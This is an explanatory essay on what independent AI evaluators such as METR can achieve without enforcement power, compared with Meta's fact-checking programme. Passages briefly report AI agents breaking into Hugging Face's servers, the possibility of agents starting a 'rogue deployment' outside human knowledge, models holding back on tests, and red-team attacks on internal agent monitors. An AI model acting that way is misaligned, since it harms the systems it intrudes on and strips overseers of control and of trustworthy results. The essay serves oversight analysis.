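# What Independent AI Evaluators Can Achieve Without Enforcement Power

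## Independent evaluators, fact-checkers and the powers they lack

Independent AI evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company who test its systems or judge how safely it works. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for behaviour the company did not intend. Some also compare a company's published safety promises with its practice. Few have any legal authority to make a company give them access or act on their findings.

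A *developer* is a company that builds and trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own work or product, such as a hospital that buys access to a chatbot to draft letters to patients. An *independent evaluator* is a person or body outside the developer that tests an AI system or assesses the developer's safety practices. *Enforcement power* is the legal authority to compel access, order changes, stop a release or impose a penalty.

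*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep the work going over time. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. Under these conditions, many evaluators that are considered independent are only partly so. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, takes no money from AI companies but relies on them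 for large amounts of free model usage.

A similar arrangement has existed for longer on social media. Facebook has had outside fact-checkers rate posts since 2016, but the company decides how to act on each rating.

### Kinds of evaluator

Invited testers see models before the public does. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, and the companies shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it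 highly robust. Tests on public products could not have answered this question, because it depended on unreleased models and on monitoring inside the companies.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. A METR team began to receive such access in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the role is too new to have standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

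Outsiders can test public models without an invitation because any customer can buy access to them or download them. The researchers behind AfroBench, a set of tests of language models in African languages, decided for themselves what to test and how, according to Adan and colleagues. Most third-party assessment relies on public products and information, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. These sources rarely show the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

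Scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index currently produced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grade several companies on the same criteria. Their assessors have to decide how to grade a company that hasn't disclosed the relevant information. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood who classified the kinds of assessment in a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little about it. Some Google DeepMind staff then found the scorecard less credible. But if assessors fill the gap with a best guess, a company with something to hide gets a better grade by not disclosing it.

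Some government institutes resemble regulators but lack their powers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, but it relies on agreements with developers for access to unreleased ones. An institute doesn't need an agreement to test models that anyone can download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, evaluated such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

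Buck also distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence, two jobs that discussions of evaluation often treat as one. A team that tests a model's safeguards by attacking them produces new facts. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that Anthropic had assembled. Either job can lead to a public conclusion based on private facts, which readers cannot check, so they have to trust the evaluator.

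The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists three uses for outside evaluators: to confirm a company's own tests, to probe the same safety claims with different methods, and to supply expertise or extra staff. A specialist brought in for expertise may design a good test without ever judging whether the company's safety claims are sound.

Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for outsiders' verification of a developer's safety and security claims through deep access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four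 not yet feasible.

### What an enforcer can do

Suppose an evaluator finds, shortly before a launch, that a model gives real help with cyberattacks. A regulator with full enforcement power could demand the internal records that explain the flaw, order the developer to fix it, block the release until it was fixed, and fine the company if it refused. An evaluator without that power has weaker options. It can confirm the problem, which the developer may not have known about, and report it privately. It can also publish the finding, as far as its contract allows, and refuse to vouch for the company.

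An evaluator's refusal to vouch is effective only if somebody wanted the endorsement. METR built a limited option to refuse into its 2026 pilot. The companies could redact private information about themselves, and METR published a statement that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the redactions were important to its conclusions. If METR had thought otherwise, it could have issued a qualified statement, much as a financial auditor issues a qualified opinion.

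In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The objection is sound about authority, because a bank supervisor's right to be in the building comes from law and the bank cannot withdraw it. But authority is only one source of influence, and Anthropic could still lose customers or political goodwill over a finding that METR published. New audit laws may also give some evaluators some of the state's power.

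### How Meta's fact-checking partnership works

Facebook, now Meta, set up the partnership in December 2016, when it was under heavy criticism for hoaxes that had circulated during that year's US presidential election. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not want the company to become an arbiter of truth, so outside organisations would decide whether a story was false and Facebook would decide what to do about it.

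*Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016) set out the first version of Facebook's fact-checking program. Facebook chose stories based on users' reports and other signals and sent them to the checkers, initially ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes. If the checkers identified a story as fake, Facebook flagged it as "disputed" and linked to their explanation. Users could still share the story after seeing a warning, but nobody could advertise it, and it might appear lower in the News Feed, the stream of posts that each user sees.

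The fact-checkers soon gained some say over what they examined. By June 2018, when the partnership had 25 members in 14 countries, Facebook had begun letting them find stories themselves, as Lyons reported in *Hard Questions* (2018). Software still suggested stories by looking for complaints and comments expressing disbelief. In *Content that fact-checkers prioritise*, Meta asks partners to focus on provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential, and to leave minor inaccuracies alone.

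Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines the six ratings that checkers choose from. *False* covers claims with no basis in fact, including fake quotes and genuine pictures offered as proof of an unrelated event. *Altered* covers images, audio or video edited or synthesised in a misleading way. *Partly False* covers posts with some factual errors, or a mixture of claims in which the false ones do not predominate. *Missing Context* covers posts that imply a false claim without stating it. The other two ratings are *Satire* and *True*. Meta's stated policy is not to change the ratings that checkers choose.

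Each rating has its own consequences. Outside the United States, Meta's *How fact-checking works* and Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* gave these rules as of April 2025:

| Rating | Notice on the post | Reach | Use in advertising | Counts towards account penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, Altered | Yes | Sharply lower | Barred | Yes |
| Partly False | Yes | Lower | Barred | No |
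| Missing Context | Yes | No recommendations; otherwise mostly unchanged | Barred | No |
| Satire, True | No, but Facebook attaches the checker's article | Unchanged | Allowed | No |

In 2018 Lyons said that rating a story false cut its future views by more than 80% on average. That figure excludes the views a story had already received, and a single check could take hours or days. Meta's software applies a rating to identical and nearly identical posts, but generally not to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can change whether a claim is true.

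Meta also penalizes accounts that keep posting false material. In 2020 two strikes within 90 days made a page a "repeat offender", according to an NBC News report that NBC Bay Area carried. Under the 2025 rules Meta moves all of a repeat offender's posts lower for 90 days, and pages, groups and websites lose the ability to advertise or earn money. Meta does not delete a post merely because a checker found it false. Lyons said publishers could appeal to the checkers by disputing a rating or offering a correction, and Facebook removed the strike if the checker accepted.

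Meta's fact-checkers need certification from an outside organization. The International Fact-Checking Network, an alliance based at the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, maintains a code of principles that requires openness about sources and funding. Poynter (2016) reported that Facebook used the list of signatories from the start to decide who could use its fact-checking tool. A second network now certifies fact-checkers in Europe.

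Facebook exempted politicians from fact-checking, which put some of the speakers with the most influence over voters beyond the checkers' reach. Clegg (2019), the company's head of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister of the UK, defended the exemption in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*. He argued that a private company should not referee political debate, and that in a democracy with a free press political speech already receives more scrutiny than any other kind. If a politician shared a link or video that checkers had already debunked, Facebook would demote it, but it would not send the politician's own claims for review. The exemption covered candidates, office-holders, many of their appointees, and parties and their leaders, but not former officials. Donald Trump gained it in November 2022 by announcing a run for president, as Poynter (2022) reported. Aaron Sharockman,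 the executive director of PolitiFact, objected that everyone should be open to checking at any time.

### The decisions that Meta kept

Meta's promise to leave ratings alone covers only one step in this process, as a dispute in 2020 showed. That May, Climate Feedback, a network of scientists in the partnership, rated as false a video from PragerU, a conservative media outlet. The video claimed that there was no evidence that carbon dioxide emissions were the dominant factor in climate change. The rating was PragerU's second strike that month and should have triggered the penalties for repeat offenders. A Facebook employee asked for a re-examination, citing "partner sensitivity" and PragerU's spending on advertisements. The labels stayed on the posts, but Facebook deleted the strikes from its internal record and told neither the checkers nor the public, as BuzzFeed News reported in *Facebook's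 Preferential Treatment Of US Conservatives Puts Its Fact-Checking Program In Danger*.

Facebook said that it deferred to checkers on ratings but that it alone managed the system for repeat offenders. PragerU's marketing chief said that the organisation knew of no Facebook staff working on its behalf and that its unpaid reach had fallen after the ratings, though it could still advertise. The checkers' work therefore had an effect, but the heavier penalty disappeared, and Facebook could remove it without contradicting any rating.

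Penalties also lapsed where nobody seems to have lobbied for leniency. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, told BuzzFeed News that pages running financial scams in Kenya kept operating after repeated fact-checks. He attributed this to a lack of attention.

Meta also controlled less conspicuous decisions. Poynter noted that checkers needed a certificate to join the partnership but that having one did not guarantee a place. Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025) reports that Meta pays for the articles that checkers link to specific posts. In 2020 Facebook could rule that a post was opinion and therefore exempt, although its later guidance leaves that judgement to the checkers. It also held the data on what the ratings achieved. Phil Chetwynd, the global news director of Agence France-Presse, then the largest partner, said that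 checkers did not get "nearly enough precise data" on the impact of their work. Meta could also close the programme. It did so in the United States in 2025, and by September 2026 it was testing a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

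In AI evaluation, outsiders similarly supply a judgement, while the company controls most of what comes before and after it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant private access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes developers as choosing when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

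Evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships had affected the design of its 2026 pilot, including an option for companies to leave without public notice. In some cases METR withheld unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

The fact-checkers were in some ways better placed than AI evaluators are. They had a shared rating scale, and Facebook had committed in advance to consequences for a false rating, even if it did not always follow through. METR's summary of its pilot covers access, redaction and withdrawal but mentions nothing that a company had to do after a bad finding. A recognised body also certified fact-checkers, whereas Brundage and colleagues were still recommending in January 2026 that the AI field create an accreditation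 programme.

Fact-checkers and AI evaluators differ most in what they judge. Fact-checkers judged Facebook users' posts, so a label on one did the company little harm. AI evaluators judge the developer's own product, and a bad finding can delay a launch, put off customers or become evidence in a lawsuit, so a developer has more reason to resist it. Facebook's staff were willing to shield a single outlet that bought advertisements, and it would be surprising if developers felt less pressure to protect a flagship model.

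However, a flaw in an AI model can hurt the company that sells it, whereas a false post mostly harmed people other than Facebook. An AI developer may therefore be glad to learn of a security hole from a friendly tester before a criminal finds it. If so, AI developers would probably be more receptive than Facebook was to findings reported privately, and more hostile to findings made public.

Access also matters more to AI evaluators than to fact-checkers, because anyone can read a public post but no outsider can examine an unreleased model without the developer's help. A developer may alter a model or the software around it at any time, whereas the post stays the same after the check. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

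Fact-checkers also make a different kind of judgement, comparing a claim with something that did or did not happen, whereas METR's question about rogue deployments concerned what agents might do. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. A procurement officer or an engineer may read an AI evaluation closely, while a fact-checking label has to work on someone scrolling past a headline. Experiments on these labels are therefore better evidence about the general public than about the professionals who buy and regulate AI.

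### From access to changed conduct

A finding usually has to pass through several stages before it changes what a company does:

1. The evaluator gets access to the system, or to the records and staff that explain it.
2. Someone chooses which systems and which risks to examine.
3. The evaluator finds a real problem and can support the finding with evidence.
4. The developer learns of it, often in private and before anyone else.
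5. The finding reaches outsiders as a report, a label or a score.
6. Some of those outsiders act on it, for example by buying a different model or writing a rule.
7. The developer or deployer changes the product or the way it works.

Some findings don't need to go through every stage. A developer may fix a flaw as soon as it reads a private report, without anything being made public. A deployer may drop a model after reading a scorecard, whatever the developer thinks of the grade. When a stage fails, an enforcer can often demand the records or order the repair, while an evaluator has to persuade the company or find someone else with a reason to press it.

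The fact-checking process was almost completed in the PragerU case. The fact-checkers could see the video, chose it, rated it and explained the rating, and Facebook attached the label. The strikes then disappeared from Facebook's records. PragerU had responded to its first strike that month with a fundraising campaign against the fact-checkers, which raised $21,637.

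## How evaluators get access and what companies may withhold

The contract that gives an evaluator access to more than a developer's public product usually also governs what the evaluator may publish. The evaluator may therefore learn a great deal that it cannot make public.

### What each level of access can support

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the public interface, either the chat window or the API, which lets a program send requests to the model. A recorded example is enough to prove that a product does something harmful. Proving that the product can't do something is much harder, because a better prompt or better tools might reveal the ability. The evaluator may also be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that the company runs in front of it. Evaluators who rely on public access can only warn about problems after the product is released.

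Access to an unreleased model lets evaluators test it before the public can use it, but does not by itself let them establish a limit on its abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR had hoped to find a level of ability that it could be confident the model did not exceed, but it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

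Access to a model's chain of thought helps an evaluator interpret its results. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, misunderstood the instructions, or recognised the test and held back. The final answer can look the same in each case, but the chain of thought may show which one occurred. However, a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that shapes its answer, so a chain of thought with no sign of bad behaviour is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

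For the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days and ran only a few tests of its own. Its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests of ability), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to research. The phrase "independent predeployment evaluation" might lead readers to assume that the evaluator produced most of the data.

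Internal documents and staff interviews let an evaluator investigate the company itself, such as how fast its research is moving, and compare a summary with the records behind it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. But because the company chooses what to hand over, an evaluator can say that the documents it saw support a claim without being able to rule out that others contradict it.

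Employee-like access should reduce this difficulty, because the evaluator can look for records that nobody thought to offer. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In a September pledge that SE Gyges quotes, Amodei described the job as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing both how models are trained and how they turn out. A team with this access could report that a company had broken one of its own rules.

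Evaluators inside a company can also attack its defences. METR lists two such three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR staff member attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In the other, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities in systems that outsiders cannot reach.

Companies use the word "embedded" for quite different arrangements. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic,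 which also signed the accord, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could satisfy a pledge worded that way with almost any of the levels of access above.

### What the contract controls

Evaluators can run existing tests in ten business days but can rarely build new ones in that time, and METR's shortage of hard tasks for Mythos 5 suggests that evaluators often need new tests. The developer also sets the release date, so if it shares a model late, the evaluator must either narrow the questions or deliver an answer after the launch.

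METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels of secrecy. Researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those working on the evaluation can see what the model writes. The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR lacks access to something, since a denial can reveal information too. When staff comment on AI companies, they may use only public information.

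These rules help persuade companies to share secrets. They also mean that a METR researcher who knows that a company's public statement is misleading cannot correct it on social media. The correction has to go into an official publication, and the company may have rights over the text.

A company with a veto can stop a report from appearing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could block their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its pre-publication check. That is reassuring about this one review, but readers can't tell from published reviews how often companies use vetoes, because they never see a vetoed review or the note explaining its terms.

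Some contracts instead let the company edit what the evaluator writes. METR drafted its summary of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version.

A redaction right is narrower than a veto, and its effect depends on what the company removes. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts on LessWrong: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions.

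Companies also leave evidence out of their own reports, and a reviewer's job may not include judging those omissions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version lacked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR stated in that review that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to exclude this evidence.

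**The right to disclose a redaction** places little burden on a company and helps readers a lot, provided the evaluator can say both that the company removed something and whether any conclusion depended on it. If the evaluator can say only that something was removed, readers can't tell whether it was a project name or a key result.

### How METR's terms changed

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* than it had accepted before, when some contracts required it to submit reports for approval. It first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

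The pilot still gave the companies considerable discretion over what became public. A company could leave for any reason, without METR announcing it, until it approved some of its non-public information for publication. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot know whether a fifth began the process and dropped out. METR's public statement on redactions omitted those METR considered less important, so readers were not told about some of the supporting details that companies removed. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting removals. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

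On October 14, 2026, METR published a general approach to risk assessment, which includes its policy on transparency. Under the terms it then used for Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out six days later under an older agreement that included a veto, because METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced the new arrangements.

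| METR publication in 2026 | The company's control | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | Could redact its own non-public information or leave silently; could not block the report | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Could review and edit the text | That Anthropic had this opportunity |
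| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment (October, older terms) | Could veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed (November) | Could redact any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and where this mattered |

The terms have improved for METR's broad assessments of companies. But in September its quick pre-launch tests, which come closest to a release decision, were still running on weaker terms.

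### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

The largest test of the new terms so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the project from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased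 models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try those models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although the access exceeded METR's expectations. The assessment, which METR calls high-access, therefore relied on records and interviews.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that can be graded. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3 times the earlier rate.

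Part of the estimate comes from a single index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the doubt. According to Brinsa, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other developers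 tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

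Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

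METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. With a redaction, METR knew the hidden result and could at least tell readers whether it supported its conclusions, but here it had no result to describe. Outsiders also have little evidence on this question, since a company can say that it takes safety seriously without publishing how much it devotes to safety.

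### What a reader can still verify

Readers can check some of METR's reasoning. They can see that the headline figure of "about twice" falls within a wide range and depends on choices about the index. With time, they could also fit a rough trend to public benchmark scores for released models. That trend wouldn't reproduce METR's result, because METR also used scores from models that Anthropic never released and the dates when most employees could start using them.

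The estimate of AI's share is much harder to check. It combines interviews, internal measures and judgement, and the public version omits some of the evidence that METR used to weigh the explanations. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert who saw all of it might therefore reach a different number.

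Anthropic's reaction provides a little more evidence. A UK parliamentary committee had asked for the unredacted report, and White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions. This is weaker evidence than a company's agreement with an uncomfortable finding usually is, because the finding supported Anthropic's own message. Amodei had been arguing publicly since September that AI was speeding up AI development and that the industry should slow down.

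Readers also have to consider METR's ties to Anthropic. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is biased, but such ties matter more when readers can't inspect the evidence and have to rely mostly on the evaluator's good faith.

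The access did reveal one fact the public would otherwise have missed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's account of METR's companion review, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

Much of METR's caution disappeared as the news spread. AP (2026) wrote in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks or the range.

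### Publishing evidence or publishing verdicts

Six weeks before the report appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made the case against this kind of report in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is one more opinion. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists have to trust only that the evaluator isn't lying, and not that it made every difficult judgement correctly.

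Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about their competitors' safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately because of social and legal barriers. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could join the debate about standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient one and present its approval as real scrutiny.

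Cotra's example is METR's August 2026 report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR explained its methods in the report but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra told readers that after a careful reading "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine", which was not true of the November assessment.

The objection is that making some evidence public does harm. Anthropic says that some of what it knows could help malicious actors and that other information, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. White's letter adds that the redacted material could accelerate other developers. If fast progress is itself the danger, documenting it by publishing ways to speed up research would make it worse. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this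 "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Both arguments are strong, but they mostly concern different evidence. Cotra's first benefit depends on companies learning how their rivals train models to behave and how they monitor those models. A company can often publish that without teaching anyone to build a more capable model. The November assessment was about the speed of research itself, where the most convincing evidence may also be the most useful to a competitor, so redaction is easier to defend there than in a report on monitoring. But the risk of helping competitors probably doesn't justify every redaction. The split of computing power between safety and capabilities, for example, would reveal something about a company's strategy but would hardly help a rival train a better model.

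Another possibility is to show the full evidence to more people, such as a second evaluator or a body bound to secrecy, without publishing it. The UK committee has since asked for a confidential copy. Each additional reader adds a risk of a leak, and attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

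### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator that relies on interviews also needs company staff who feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Part of the dispute that followed was about METR.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR as the reason (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni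 believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also quotes the company as describing a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared or with whom.

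The two accounts may be at least partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something that company policy forbids sharing. Without knowing what the researchers and METR told each other, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for helping an investigator.

The dismissals may affect other employees regardless of who is right. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who has read Korbak's account and isn't sure what they are allowed to say has good reason to give an evaluator shorter answers. The evaluator would still hold all the interviews in its contract and might never notice that employees were saying less. Written rules on what staff may tell a named evaluator, agreed before the interviews begin, would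 reduce this risk. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four assessors it signed in November.

### Testing without an invitation

Uninvited testers avoid most of these problems. No contract lets the developer veto or redact their findings, and they don't need its staff to cooperate. But they are bound by the terms of service they accept when they open an account. A safety test often involves trying to make a model do something forbidden, such as give instructions for a weapon. The company's monitoring software can flag this as misuse, and the company may suspend the account.

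In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of suspension or legal action was discouraging researchers from good-faith work, and that companies' own access programmes for researchers were a poor substitute because they lacked independence. They asked developers to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects the researchers' accounts, for example by letting a trusted outside body such as a university vet them, or by giving them a fair way to appeal against a suspension.

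Criminals might claim to be researchers. Vetting by a third party would prevent much of this, but testers would then need that party's approval before they could test the product. A developer can waive only its own legal claims, so its promise not to sue would not bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems a test had damaged.

A safe harbour would make it safer to test a model through its public interface, but it would not give testers any higher level of access. It would not have let an outsider check, for example, how Anthropic divides its computing power. Testers of downloadable models need a safe harbour less because they can run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no account to suspend and may not know about the test.

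## How much evaluators are able to check

Even an evaluator with good access can examine only a small part of what exists. *Coverage* is the share of relevant items, systems or risks that evaluators actually examine, and it shrinks in stages. Evaluators test only some models, finish some tests too late to matter, and publish results that may go out of date before anyone relies on them. Fact-checkers' coverage shrinks at the same stages, but it is easier to measure because social media posts are public and Meta publishes figures for the European Union.

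### How one fact-check reaches many posts

Between July and December 2024, Meta used over 150,000 fact-checking articles to label and slow the spread of more than 27 million posts on Facebook in the EU, or about 180 posts per article. On Instagram, 43,000 articles covered a million posts, or about 23 per article. Software labeled nearly all of these posts by applying each rating to copies of the rated post, since the checkers could never have reviewed 27 million posts themselves.

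These totals don't show what share of false posts got a label, because nobody knows how many false posts there were. For *Before Shutdown, Meta's Fact-Checking Program Only Labeled 14 Percent*, Dimitriadis, Maitland and Sadeghi (2025) searched Meta's platforms for posts that advanced 30 false narratives from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Meta had labelled 14% of the posts they found. The figure covers state propaganda identified by their employer, the ratings company NewsGuard, so it may not hold for other falsehoods. But a low figure is unsurprising, since Meta's matching usually misses reworded posts.

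Some claims never reach the matching stage because no fact-checker takes them on. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that fact-checkers chose what to check based more on feasibility than on how much attention a narrative was getting. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a French study that used as its control group similar claims that Agence France-Presse (AFP) had decided not to verify, sometimes because it lacked time or could not find definitive evidence. A claim that is hard to disprove is therefore more likely to circulate without a label, whatever harm it does.

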